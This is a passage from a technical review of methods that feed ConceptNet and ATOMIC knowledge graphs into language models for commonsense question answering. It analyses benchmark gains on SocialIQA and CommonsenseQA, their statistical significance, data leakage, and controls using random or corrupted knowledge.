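At first, Chang and colleagues didn't stop at the triples attached to each keyword. They looked for the shortest path through ConceptNet between a word in the scene and a word in the answer, hoping that the path would explain the connection. Between "barbecue" and "attend" they found:

barbecue → (is a) dish → (synonym) serve → (synonym) attend

Each link is defensible on its own. A barbecue can be a dish of food, to dish something up is to serve it, and to serve customers is to attend to them. But Cameron's barbecue is a party, and her friends attend by turning up. The path switches from the party to the food at the first link and from "dish" as a noun to "dish" as a verb at the second, and it ends at "attend" in the sense of waiting on someone. ConceptNet does not mark these switches, and a program that measures relevance by path length would even count the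 path as evidence for the answer.

The researchers gave up on paths and kept only directly attached triples, but found that some of those were irrelevant too. Another system, *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019), had trouble one step earlier, when matching words to entries in the graph. For the question "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", simple matching returns "sort", which has nothing to do with the question, and "close", which could refer to distance or to shutting a door.

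Yan and colleagues measured this noise by asking five people to rate the triples that a standard search had found for 30 questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of general everyday knowledge. The raters thought 72% of the triples made sense as statements. The average helpfulness rating was 0.90 on a scale where 0 means unrelated, 1 means related but not leading to the answer, and 2 means leading directly to it.

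### Training on triples rewritten as sentences

The simplest way to combine graph and text is to turn the triples into text and train the model on it. Chang and colleagues wrote a template for each ConceptNet relation, so (barbecue, HasContext, cooking) became "barbecue is a word used in the context of cooking". They then hid either "barbecue" or "cooking" and trained RoBERTa to fill the gap, as in its original training on ordinary text. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on SocialIQA as usual.

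For ConceptNet, they trained only on triples that the keyword search had found for SocialIQA questions. For ATOMIC, they trained on the whole graph because it overlaps so much with SocialIQA. They replaced PersonX and PersonY with common last names to avoid gender bias, and used another model to fill the blanks in events such as "PersonX meets _ for lunch".

This method doesn't need the graph after training. The model also can't disregard a bad triple when it answers, because what it learned from the triple is already mixed into its parameters.

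### Attention over retrieved triples

Their other method keeps the triples separate and uses attention to weight them for each question. Attention is the operation language models use to compute how much each word should draw on each other word.

Let the input have l tokens, and let d be the length of the list of numbers that RoBERTa produces for each token (1,024 here). RoBERTa's output is then a table H_R with l rows and d columns. The k = 30 retrieved triples form a second table, H_KG, with k rows and d columns. The method first passes both tables through the same learned transformation, with weights W₁ and offsets b₁:

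Ĥ_R = H_R W₁ + b₁,  Ĥ_KG = H_KG W₁ + b₁.

It then computes

H_R^KG = softmax(Ĥ_R Ĥ_KGᵀ / √d) H_KG.

The product Ĥ_R Ĥ_KGᵀ gives a score for each pair of token and triple, which is high when the two match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Softmax turns each token's 30 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If there were only three triples, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last multiplication replaces each token with the weighted average of the triples.

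A final stage joins this table to RoBERTa's own output, with ⊕ meaning that the two sit side by side:

H̃ = [H_R ⊕ H_R^KG] W₂ + b₂.

It takes the largest value in each column of H̃ and passes the result to a small network that gives the answer its score.

Because the weights must add up to 1, a token always receives a blend of triples, even if all 30 are useless. The model can only learn to discount the blend later, through W₂. Yan and colleagues raise the same objection to graph methods that divide attention among one phrase's links, since this assumes at least one link is relevant. Their own system divides attention across the whole graph, so a wrongly matched phrase can receive almost none.

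For step 4, converting triples into numbers, Chang and colleagues tried three methods. TransE learns a list of numbers for every phrase and relation so that adding the first phrase's list to the relation's gives a list close to the second phrase's. Retrofitting takes existing lists of numbers for words and pulls each word closer to its neighbours in ConceptNet. The third method writes the triple as a sentence and runs it through a ready-made sentence encoder.

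### Graph neural networks

Attention as used here treats the triples as a list of separate facts. A graph neural network also uses the connections between them. It starts with a list of numbers for each phrase. In each round, it updates each phrase's numbers using those of the phrases linked to it, so after two rounds a phrase's numbers reflect phrases up to two links away.

KagNet used a knowledge graph to answer CommonsenseQA questions. It linked question words to answer words by paths of up to three links and discarded paths with low TransE scores. It then ran a graph neural network over the remaining graph, encoded each path as a sequence, and used attention to weight the paths. Fine-tuned BERT-large scored 55.8% without the graph and 57.2% with it. That was the best published result as of May 2019, but the gain was fewer than 20 more correct answers on 1,241 questions.

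Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, went after the irrelevant phrases. Following ConceptNet links three steps out from the words in a question brings in more than 400 phrases on average, including "holiday" and "river bank" in a case where neither had any bearing. They stopped at two steps and had the language model judge each phrase v by how probable its text was given the question and answer z:

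ρ_v = f_head(f_enc([text(z); text(v)])).

They kept the 200 phrases with the highest ρ and passed the scores on to the network. This fills the gap in Chang and colleagues' ranking, because the score depends on the question. Yasunaga and colleagues also added z to the graph as a node of its own, linked to every phrase that the question or answer mentions. In each round, a node t updates its numbers h by

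h_t ← f_n(Σ α_st m_st) + h_t,

where m_st is the message from neighbour s and α_st is an attention weight that takes ρ into account. Text and graph can then influence each other in every round instead of meeting only at the end. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN beat the fine-tuned language model by 4.7 points, and on questions containing a negation by 4.6, where earlier graph systems had gained 0.6.

*GreaseLM* (2022) mixed the text and the graph more thoroughly. Its lower layers process only text, and its upper layers pass information back and forth between the two.

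The gains on CommonsenseQA are larger than the variation between training runs. Over four runs, Yan and colleagues' own system raised RoBERTa from 68.7% to 73.6%, with a spread of about half a point. But the people who wrote CommonsenseQA's questions started from ConceptNet, which gives systems that use ConceptNet an advantage. On CODAH, a commonsense test written to trip up models, plain RoBERTa scored 83.1%. All seven earlier graph modules in the comparison scored lower, between 82.1% and 83.1%, and only the new system did better, at 84.3%. The networks may also be doing less than their design suggests, since *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) found that a very simple graph-based counter could beat all of them on CommonsenseQA.

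### Results on SocialIQA

These are Chang and colleagues' scores on the development questions, after training on the full training set:

| Model | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large baseline | 78.0% | |
| Training on ConceptNet sentences first | 76.8% | −1.2 |
| Training on ATOMIC sentences first | 79.1% | +1.1 |
| Attention over ConceptNet triples, TransE | 78.5% | +0.5 |
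| Attention over ConceptNet triples, retrofitted words | 78.7% | +0.7 |
| Attention over ConceptNet triples, sentence encoder | 79.2% | +1.2 |

Training on ConceptNet made the model worse, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant triples. The same graph helped slightly when the model could weigh the triples for each question. TransE performed worst of the three encodings, which the researchers suggest is because it represents each item with only 100 numbers, while the others use 300 and 512.

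They also repeated the comparison with a small share of the training questions:

| Model | 5% of training data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large baseline | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Training on ATOMIC first | 72.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| Attention over ConceptNet, sentence encoder | 69.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

Knowledge from a graph should help most when a model has few training examples, and for ATOMIC it did, with gains of 2.6 points using 5% of the training data and 3.0 using 20%. The attention method fell below the baseline at 5%. A likely reason is that W₁ and W₂ add about three million parameters, and 5% of the training data is only about 1,670 questions.

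Chang and colleagues conclude that both methods work. The ATOMIC and ConceptNet results have different weaknesses, though.

### The overlap between ATOMIC and SocialIQA

Sap and colleagues split SocialIQA by ATOMIC event, so a researcher can train on the events behind the training questions without using those behind the development and test questions. Chang and colleagues trained on all of ATOMIC, including the events behind the development and test questions.

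In one SocialIQA question, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the right answer to what Alex will want to do next is "mop up". For the ATOMIC event behind this scene, crowd workers wrote down what PersonX wants next. If one of them wrote something like "to clean it up", a model trained on that entry has practically seen the answer. The match won't be exact, because SocialIQA's workers wrote their own answers. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the model has probably seen related information about the development and test questions.

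Some of the gain may still be legitimate, since ATOMIC also teaches a model about everyday events in general. Training only on the events that Sap and colleagues set aside for training would separate this effect from the benefit of having already seen the tested events, but the published results include no such run. Without one, the ATOMIC gains at every data size are an upper limit on what the graph contributes to questions about new events.

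### How large is a gain of one point?

The ConceptNet results don't have this leak, so the best attention variant is the fairer test of whether a graph helps. Its gain of 1.2 points is about 23 more correct answers out of 1,954.

The standard error of a single score of 78% on 1,954 questions is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1954) ≈ 0.9 points.

For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of questions, it would be about 1.3 points, larger than the gain. But both models answered the same questions, which allows a tighter comparison. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only the share d on which exactly one of them is right adds noise:

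standard error ≈ √(d / 1954).

If d is 10%, the attention model corrects about 109 of the baseline's wrong answers and gets wrong about 86 that the baseline got right. The standard error is then 0.7 points, and the gain is 1.7 times that. The usual threshold is about 2, so the gain is suggestive but not established. The gain would meet that threshold at d = 6% but not at d = 15%. Chang and colleagues do not report d.

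In a similar study, *Semantic Categorization of Social Knowledge for Commonsense Question Answering*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2021) ran paired tests on SocialIQA's 2,224 test questions, also with RoBERTa-large. A gain of 1.5 points was statistically significant, but a gain of 1.3 points narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so a gain of 1.2 points on a slightly smaller set would probably not be significant either.

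The way Chang and colleagues chose their scores adds to the doubt. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model and reported the best result on the development set, the same questions they used for the comparison. The baseline got the same search, so some of the upward bias cancels out. But they compared five graph variants with one baseline, and even if none of the five were better than the baseline, the best of them would still tend to score about half a point higher by chance.

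Scores can also vary hugely between training runs. *Go Beyond Plain Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on the same task, reports that the RoBERTa baseline scored from 32.9% to 78.0% depending on the training settings, with an average of 63.8%. The lowest runs did no better than guessing. Adding RoBERTa's usual fill-in-the-gap exercise during fine-tuning raised the average to 69.4% and the best run to 78.4%. The best ConceptNet result is only 0.8 points ahead of that stronger baseline.

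The companion paper also has the most damaging comparison, because several changes that involve no knowledge graph did just as well:

| Change to RoBERTa-large | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Showing the model all three answers at once | 78.9% |
| Extra attention between scene, question and answer | 79.2% |
| Adding features from another language model, GPT-2 | 78.6–79.7% |
| Training first on three other multiple-choice tests | 79.3% |
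| Attention over ConceptNet triples | 79.2% |

The system in the second row adds an attention layer much like the one in the ConceptNet system, but this layer compares parts of the question with one another and receives no triples. It scores exactly the same as the ConceptNet system, so the ConceptNet gain may come from the extra layer rather than the knowledge. Only testing a version of the ConceptNet system with irrelevant triples could settle this.

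Wang and colleagues found something similar with ATOMIC. They gave RoBERTa a tag naming the ATOMIC relation each question was about, such as xNeed for questions about what someone had to do first. The tag contains no fact about people, yet it raised the test score from 77.0% to 78.3%, slightly above the 78.0% scored by a system that retrieved ten ATOMIC sentences for each question. Random tags lowered the score to 75.3%, so the model was using the content of the tags.

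Gains also shrink on new questions. That ATOMIC retrieval system beat Wang and colleagues' baseline by 2.1 points on the development set but by only 1.0 on the test set. Chang and colleagues combined five of their systems, including the ConceptNet one, and got 81.1% on the development questions but 78.3% on the test questions. Some of that drop is because the test questions were harder, since people also scored 2.5 points lower on them. Chang and colleagues give no test score for the ConceptNet system alone.

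### Results with newer models

Researchers still use newer versions of all these methods, though mostly with small or older models. *Training on triples* now tends to mean training on quiz questions made from them. A program uses a template to turn a triple into a question, with the triple's second phrase as the right answer and wrong answers taken from other triples. In one example, Robin is really tired, and the model has to choose between resting, giving an ice cream cone to a little girl and telling someone their start date. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 443 million parameters, on questions from an expanded version of ATOMIC, each paired with a computer-generated picture of the scene. The model's accuracy on SocialIQA, which it was not trained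 on, rose from 47.8% to 68.0%, and to 69.0% after they added questions about real photographs and removed implausible items.

That gain is far beyond sampling error. The ATOMIC overlap applies here too, but it can't explain the whole gain, because the same kind of training also helps on other tests. In an earlier system that Park and colleagues list, training on questions from ATOMIC raised RoBERTa-large's score on CommonsenseQA from 45.0% to 64.2%. Much of the improvement may come from practice at picking one of several answers. DeBERTa reaches 80.1% when it trains on SocialIQA directly, so training on questions from ATOMIC only partly substitutes for that.

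Park and colleagues say that their model outperforms GPT-4, which they list at 57.0% on SocialIQA. That figure comes from an earlier paper and is 13 points below the score of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. The low score is more likely due to the prompt or to how GPT-4's answers were read than to a lack of social knowledge.

*Putting triples in the prompt* is the easiest method to use with a large model, but the results depend heavily on how the system selects them. In *Beyond Textual Context*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) matched words from each question to ConceptNet and added the matching triples as plain text. The accuracy of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 dropped from 71.8% to 71.0% on SocialIQA and from 78.4% to 70.8% on CommonsenseQA. The accuracy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell by almost the same amounts.

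Selecting triples more carefully can make a graph help rather than hurt. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes KnowGPT, which chooses both which triples to include and how to word them. It raised GPT-3.5 from 71.0% to 81.8% on CommonsenseQA, ahead of GPT-4 without a graph at 78.6%. One way of extracting triples, used alone, reached only 73.9%. Wording also mattered. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered correctly when the knowledge came as sentences but struggled when it came as triples. CommonsenseQA's link to ConceptNet inflates KnowGPT's gain, which is also weak evidence about reasoning about motives and feelings.

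*Encoding the graph and attending to it* is the closest match to Chang and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues ran the retrieved triples through a separate graph encoder, aligned the output with the question through attention, and fine-tuned the language model on the task. On SocialIQA, fine-tuned Qwen1.5 scored 76.5% without triples, 77.2% with triples as text and 78.0% with the encoded graph. Llama 2 gained almost the same 1.5 points in total. When they replaced the attention step with a simple conversion, the score fell to 70.8%, worse than using no graph. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of about 8%, but that is not the gain over the same model fine-tuned without a graph.

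| Method | Model | Test | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions from ATOMIC, with pictures (Park and colleagues, 2026) | DeBERTa-v3-large | SocialIQA | 47.8% | 68.0% |
| Triples as text (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Qwen1.5 14B | SocialIQA | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| Triples as text (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Qwen1.5 14B, fine-tuned | SocialIQA | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Graph encoder and attention (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Qwen1.5 14B, fine-tuned | SocialIQA | 76.5% | 78.0% |
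| Selected triples in the prompt (KnowGPT, 2025) | GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 71.0% | 81.8% |

*Graph neural networks* are now mostly used for questions other than commonsense ones. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) treats preventing unsupported claims about specific or recent facts as the most important use of graphs with language models. In *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), adding a graph network to IBM's Granite 3.3, which has 8 billion parameters, raised its score from 52 to 92 on questions about people's nationality and from 8 to 50 on questions about their occupations. A model can't work out a stranger's nationality from general experience, whereas its training text includes countless stories in which someone spills food and cleans it up.

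*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) taught models during their initial training to treat synonyms as one concept. This helped on tests of scientific and factual knowledge but made no difference on three commonsense tests. Because the added material was synonyms, not facts about people, the result is only indirect evidence about ATOMIC. *IntentQA* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that training on one commonsense question set carries over well to others, while training on commonsense graphs does not. Chang and colleagues' scores offer limited support for this, at 79.3% after training on other question sets and 76.8% after training on ConceptNet.

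None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. No one seems to have tested whether ConceptNet or ATOMIC triples would improve or worsen such a model's answers about people.

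## What happens when the supplied knowledge is wrong or random

Chang and colleagues' ConceptNet system gained 1.2 points on SocialIQA, but so did a system with a similar extra layer and no graph. Extra parameters and training on multiple-choice questions can raise a score even if the model doesn't use the knowledge. Meaningless input may also help, because a little noise during training can keep a model from memorising its training questions. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) shows that models can solve some benchmarks using simple surface features, without the ability the benchmarks are meant to test.

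A correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the supplied knowledge or what it had already learned. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the euro as the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The graph may contain a path from Paris to France to the euro, but the model probably knew the answer already. Similarly, a model that receives a triple about people wanting to clean up after a spill could answer "mop up" without using the triple.

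One way to test the effect of wrong or random knowledge is to change the knowledge a model receives and keep everything else fixed. Four experiments run between 2020 and 2023 took this approach. They used general commonsense and science questions, or tasks such as finding disease names in medical text, and none used SocialIQA or ATOMIC.

### Damaging the graph after training

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained question-answering systems with ConceptNet, froze them, and then altered every link in the graph. Each system combined BERT-base, a small language model, with either the Relation Network, which weighs paths between question words and answer words, or MHGRN, a graph neural network. The test questions came from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a four-option test of elementary science.

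Take the link (child, AtLocation, classroom). The researchers had five ways of spoiling it:

- swap its relation with that of another random link;
- replace AtLocation with the relation that a separate model rates least plausible;
- replace "classroom" with a phrase that has no link to "child";
- delete it, along with all but ten links in the graph;
- let a program, trained by trial and error, pick implausible relations that keep the system's accuracy as high as possible.

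These are the results for the Relation Network, averaged over three runs:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 56.9% | 66.8% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| Implausible relations | 53.4% | 66.8% |
| Links rewired | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Relations chosen by the trained program | 55.2% | 67.3% |
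| Graph component's output set to zero | 53.1% | 64.8% |

Raman and colleagues conclude that a graph can be altered extensively with little or no effect on performance. This fairly describes the results on OpenBookQA, where the system did as well with ten links as with all of ConceptNet. Even with the graph component's output set to zero, the system kept 2.8 of the 4.8 points it had gained, so those 2.8 points can't come from facts.

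On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple alterations eliminated the gain, so the system did depend on which relation connected which phrases. The trained program kept about half of the gain with relations that make little sense to people. But the program was rewarded for keeping accuracy high, so it searched for whatever labels the frozen system happened to respond to. Its success shows that the system uses the graph differently from a person, but not that the system ignores it.

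The researchers also tested the explanations that path-weighing systems offer. Such a system can display the path it weighted most, which developers present as the reason for its answer. Three people rated these paths for 30 questions per test that MHGRN had answered correctly. One question asked what type of cards James chose instead of printed ones because he wanted to be more personal. The path weighted most was (print, Antonym, handwritten) with the original graph, which makes sense, and (print, NotDesires, handwritten) with the altered graph, which doesn't.

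Most paths were poor even with the original graph. On CommonsenseQA they averaged 0.36 out of 1 for readability and 0.08 for relevance to the question and answer. After the alteration, they averaged 0.35 and 0.12. The raters agreed only slightly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.19), and the sample included paths to wrong answers, which may have lowered the averages. Still, the displayed path is weak evidence of why a system chose its answer.

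### Counting links

*GNN is a Counter?* examined what graph neural networks do with relations on CommonsenseQA by retraining three systems, including KagNet and QA-GNN, with a penalty that pushes unneeded parameters to zero. Accuracy didn't fall. In all three systems, the layer that records what each phrase means shrank to almost nothing. So did the layer for QA-GNN's relevance scores, which Yasunaga and colleagues had added to keep out irrelevant phrases. The layer that encodes the type of each link survived.

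They then built a much simpler module from what was left. A tiny network looks at a link's relation and at whether each end is a question word, an answer word or something else, and gives the link a number w between 0 and 1. Every phrase starts at h = 0. In each of two rounds, the link from phrase s to phrase t adds the value of s to its own, and t takes the sum over its links:

e_st ← e_st + h_s,  h_t ← Σ e_st,

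where e_st starts at w. After two rounds, the node that stands for the whole question holds a weighted count of the links up to two steps away. The system adds this count to the language model's own score for the answer.

| Added to RoBERTa-large | Trainable parameters in the graph module | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0% | – |
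| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| QA-GNN | 2.8 million | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Weighted counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

A cruder version, which only counted how often each kind of link occurred, still scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. Neither version takes into account which words are linked. Both treat a link between "barbecue" and "cooking" the same as one between "funeral" and "church" if the relation and the positions match, so they can't use the fact that barbecues involve cooking.

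So the graph did carry useful information, which added almost six points on CommonsenseQA, but it was probably just simple information about which words go together. The way people wrote the questions explains part of this. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave workers a ConceptNet phrase and several others linked to it by the same relation, and asked them to write questions that mention the first phrase and have one of the others as the answer. The right answer therefore always has a ConceptNet link to a word in the question, though so do some of the wrong ones. OpenBookQA wasn't built from ConceptNet, and the counter worked there too, so the writing procedure can't be the whole explanation.

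The study also gives an idea of how much answers vary by chance. Two training runs of the same counter, with the same knowledge, each scored about 74%, but both were right on only 69% of the questions. So on about one question in ten, one run was right and the other wrong. With that rate of disagreement on SocialIQA, Chang and colleagues' 1.2-point gain would not be statistically significant.

### Deciding when to use the graph

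One reply to these findings is that the graph helps with some questions and gets in the way of others, and that a system should learn the difference. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, trained one model with the graph and one without, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to each answer option. For a correct option they computed

s = p(with graph) − p(without graph),

and for a wrong option the same with the sign reversed, so s is positive whenever the graph moved the probability in the right direction. If s was above a small threshold, they labelled the graph useful for that option. They then trained another model to predict the label, and used its prediction to decide how much weight each of the first two models should get.

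The researchers first calculated how well a system could do if it always had the true labels. On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa-large scored 70.6% without a graph and 73.3% with MHGRN. Accuracy rose to 81.4% when the labels were used to choose between the two models, and to 98.6% when they were also used to pick out the useful parts of the graph. This differs from a true oracle condition, which supplies a fact, because the experimenters supplied information calculated from the correct answer. A system with that information could approach 100% even with a mediocre graph.

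When the system predicted the labels itself, it beat the best alternative by 0.5 to 2.8 points across six pairings of language model and graph component. The alternatives included averaging the two models, which is a demanding comparison. Training on random labels gave worse results, so the predictor had learned something from the real labels. On the official CommonsenseQA leaderboard, though, a version of the system scored 75.9%, only 0.3 points above an earlier entry with the same components.

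Chan and colleagues also tried a version that always used the graph but learned which parts to attend to. In one case it scored 51.5% on OpenBookQA, compared with 68.7% for RoBERTa without a graph. They suggest that this training pushes a model to find something useful in every graph, including the many that contain nothing useful. This training raises b, meaning that more answers are broken.

That 68.7% baseline casts doubt on the earlier comparisons, because *GNN is a Counter?* reported 64.8% on OpenBookQA for the same language model without a graph. The 3.9-point difference between the baselines is larger than the 3.0 points that QA-GNN appeared to add. With the stronger baseline, none of Chan and colleagues' three ordinary graph components gave a clear gain on OpenBookQA, and the counter's lead would shrink from 5.5 points to 1.6.

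### Matched facts, random facts and noise

Raman and colleagues damaged the graph only after training, so their systems had learned from real facts. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, replaced the knowledge during training as well. They tested five published systems that add facts from a knowledge graph to BERT-like models during fine-tuning, using 12 datasets. They gave each system facts that matched the names in the text in one condition and randomly drawn facts in another. For some systems, a third condition used random numbers instead of facts. Each result is an average of five runs, and most are F1 scores, which fall for both wrong and missed answers.

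| System and task | No added knowledge | Matched facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, names in medical text | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, names in financial text | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| ERNIE, types of people and things | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

The last two columns show that the matched facts contribute almost nothing, though without those columns the table would look like four successes for added knowledge. The first column is less reliable than the others because Fu and colleagues took its figures from earlier publications, and in LUKE's case from a different underlying model. ERNIE and LUKE had also learned facts about names in their original training, which all the conditions share, so the experiment tests only the facts added during fine-tuning.

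Fu and colleagues blame the size and messiness of the graphs. When they attached more triples to each name, the difference between matched and random facts shrank overall. To fix this, they replaced Wikidata, which has over 80 million entries, with short triples built on WordNet, a dictionary-like collection of 117,000 concepts. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the model received "Grumpy Cat cat animal".

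On FewRel, a test of identifying how two named things are related, BERT scored 87.3 with matched triples, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 with none. A model that uses the facts should show this pattern, since the right ones help and the wrong ones hurt. The evidence from the other two tests is weaker, because the gap between matched and random triples was 0.4 points on one, and scores with random triples varied by almost nine points between runs on the other. In a small trial with ChatGPT, accuracy was 88% both without triples and with Wikidata triples, and 92% with cleaned triples.

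### Did the questions need the graph?

Another reply is that the tests rarely required the graph's knowledge. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) estimates from labelled samples that about 27% (±9 points) of CommonsenseQA questions don't concern commonsense knowledge. If a model can already answer most of the rest without the graph, random facts and matched facts will produce similar scores, however well the model uses them.

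True facts can also fail to settle a question. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation* (2021) examined 50 errors by a model that received ConceptNet facts as sentences. In 21 of them, the facts didn't separate the right answer from the wrong one. For one question, the model received both "airplanes can slow down" and "airplanes can speed up". In another 13, the search found no fact for one of the options that mattered. Random-knowledge controls can't distinguish a model that ignores its facts from one that uses them but can't determine the answer from them.

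### Irrelevant and conflicting context in 2026

Large models now usually receive knowledge in the prompt, and recent tests of this method give different results. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 factual questions answerable from Wikidata. Each prompt held 50 triples, including those needed to reach the answer. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model's words overlap with the official answer.

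For four of the models, Canedo kept the needed triples and replaced all the others with triples about something unrelated. The score rose by 0.003 overall and by only 0.015 on questions that the models couldn't answer unaided. So removing irrelevant facts, which helped BERT, made no measurable difference to these models as long as the needed facts were present.

Replacing the whole set with triples from another question was far more damaging. The score fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. The remaining score came from that stored knowledge, since the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

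Canedo also retracts a finding from an early version of the study, that graphs hurt on questions needing three or more steps. In that version, the prompt with the graph included an instruction to use only the supplied facts, and the prompt without the graph didn't. That instruction alone cut the score from 0.299 to 0.035 when there were no facts to use. With the same instruction in both conditions, the graph helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

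Some models tolerate irrelevant material better than others. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models tested kept their accuracy on a four-step deduction when 32 irrelevant rules surrounded it. At least three still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model dropped to 65% with 64. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length about images mentioned irrelevant details more often than their base models did, and often treated those details as evidence.

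Facts that are relevant but incomplete seem harder to handle. Pham and colleagues built five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 factual questions. One was intact, and another lacked a necessary link, so the right response was that the information was insufficient. The 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 62.8% with the intact graph and 55.4% with the link missing. Adding notes on which facts were relevant raised the first score to 69.0% but lowered the second to 47.4%, because the remaining facts still looked relevant.

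A separate check on whether the facts were sufficient raised the second score to 67.9%. But about 99% of the graphs with a missing link also contained an "unknown entity" label, and the check may have learned to detect that label. The check also made the model decline some questions it could have answered.

The same study tested systems that decide whether to search after seeing only the question, so they can't judge the quality of the evidence first. One of them skipped 68% of searches, and its accuracy fell by 9.7 points on the questions where the graph contradicted what the model was likely to remember.

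### What carries over to questions about people

The doubt about earlier gains also applies to Chang and colleagues' result on SocialIQA, because their system worked much like the ones in these experiments and they didn't test it with random triples.

The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to SocialIQA. Counting links should work less well there because many wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same scene, so they fit its words equally well. Li and colleagues found that Gopher, given only the answer options, beat guessing by more than 32 points on HellaSwag and more than 23 on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, but by almost nothing on SocialIQA.

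Random facts are also an easier test than the errors a system that reasons about people will meet in practice. A model can easily ignore a statement about watering plants in a scene set in an elevator. The ATOMIC entry "is betrayed" is harder to dismiss in a story about business partners, because some business partners are betrayed. Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples do no harm is therefore little evidence about the effect of plausible errors like this one.

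The closest test on social questions is in *The Culture Within* (2026), in which researchers gave three models a scenario and a norm that contradicts the real one. They thought naming the country might help a model resist the false norm, since it could check the norm against what it knew about the place. It didn't help, and two of the models followed the false norm more often. Llama's resistance fell by 14.0 points on questions it answered correctly when given only the country, and by 5.9 points on the others. Part of that difference may be because Llama had more right answers to lose in the first group. One explanation the researchers offer is that naming the country makes the norm look like a fact about that country, so the model doesn't question it.

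These models clearly used the norm they received, unlike the systems that Fu and colleagues tested. This can help when the norm is right. Models in *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) struggled with questions that depend on norms unless the prompt stated those norms. But because the models use the norm they are given, a plausible false norm is a more informative control than a random one. A control also needs questions that the model can't already answer. *AwarenessBench* (2026) offers a small set of 127 SocialIQA questions, excluding ambiguous items and any that three earlier models had solved. Nobody seems to have compared matched, random and false knowledge on questions like these.

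## Having a model write out its own background knowledge

A knowledge graph supplies outside facts, but a large language model may already contain the fact it needs and still get a question wrong because nothing in the wording prompts it to use that fact. Having the model write out relevant background knowledge before it answers may be enough to correct this. Researchers call this knowledge introspection.

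Writing a statement down can change the answer because a language model computes each new word from all the text before it. Putting "people in a full elevator cannot avoid touching" before the question shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, whether a person or the model wrote the statement. Introspection resembles chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, but introspection produces general background statements rather than an argument about the particular question.

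### Self-Talk

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had small language models generate both questions and answers about a scene:

1. The researchers wrote a set of question openings for each test, such as "What is the purpose of", and a model completed each opening in five ways.
2. The model then answered each completed question ten times, in at most ten tokens. The researchers called these answers clarifications.
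3. A scoring model read every answer option together with each clarification in turn, and kept the clarification that made that option most probable.
4. The option with the best score won.

The models were not fine-tuned for this. On SocialIQA's test questions, the best setup without clarifications scored 41.1%, the best with self-written clarifications 43.9%, and the best with clarifications from COMET 45.3%. Some of the 2.8-point gain from self-written clarifications may come from the scoring model, which was GPT-2 Large in the first setup and the bigger GPT-2 XL in the second. But averaged over the same scoring models, clarifications written by the GPT-2 models added 1.7 to 2.2 points on the development questions. On CommonsenseQA, the procedure lowered the test score from 34.0% to 26.9%.

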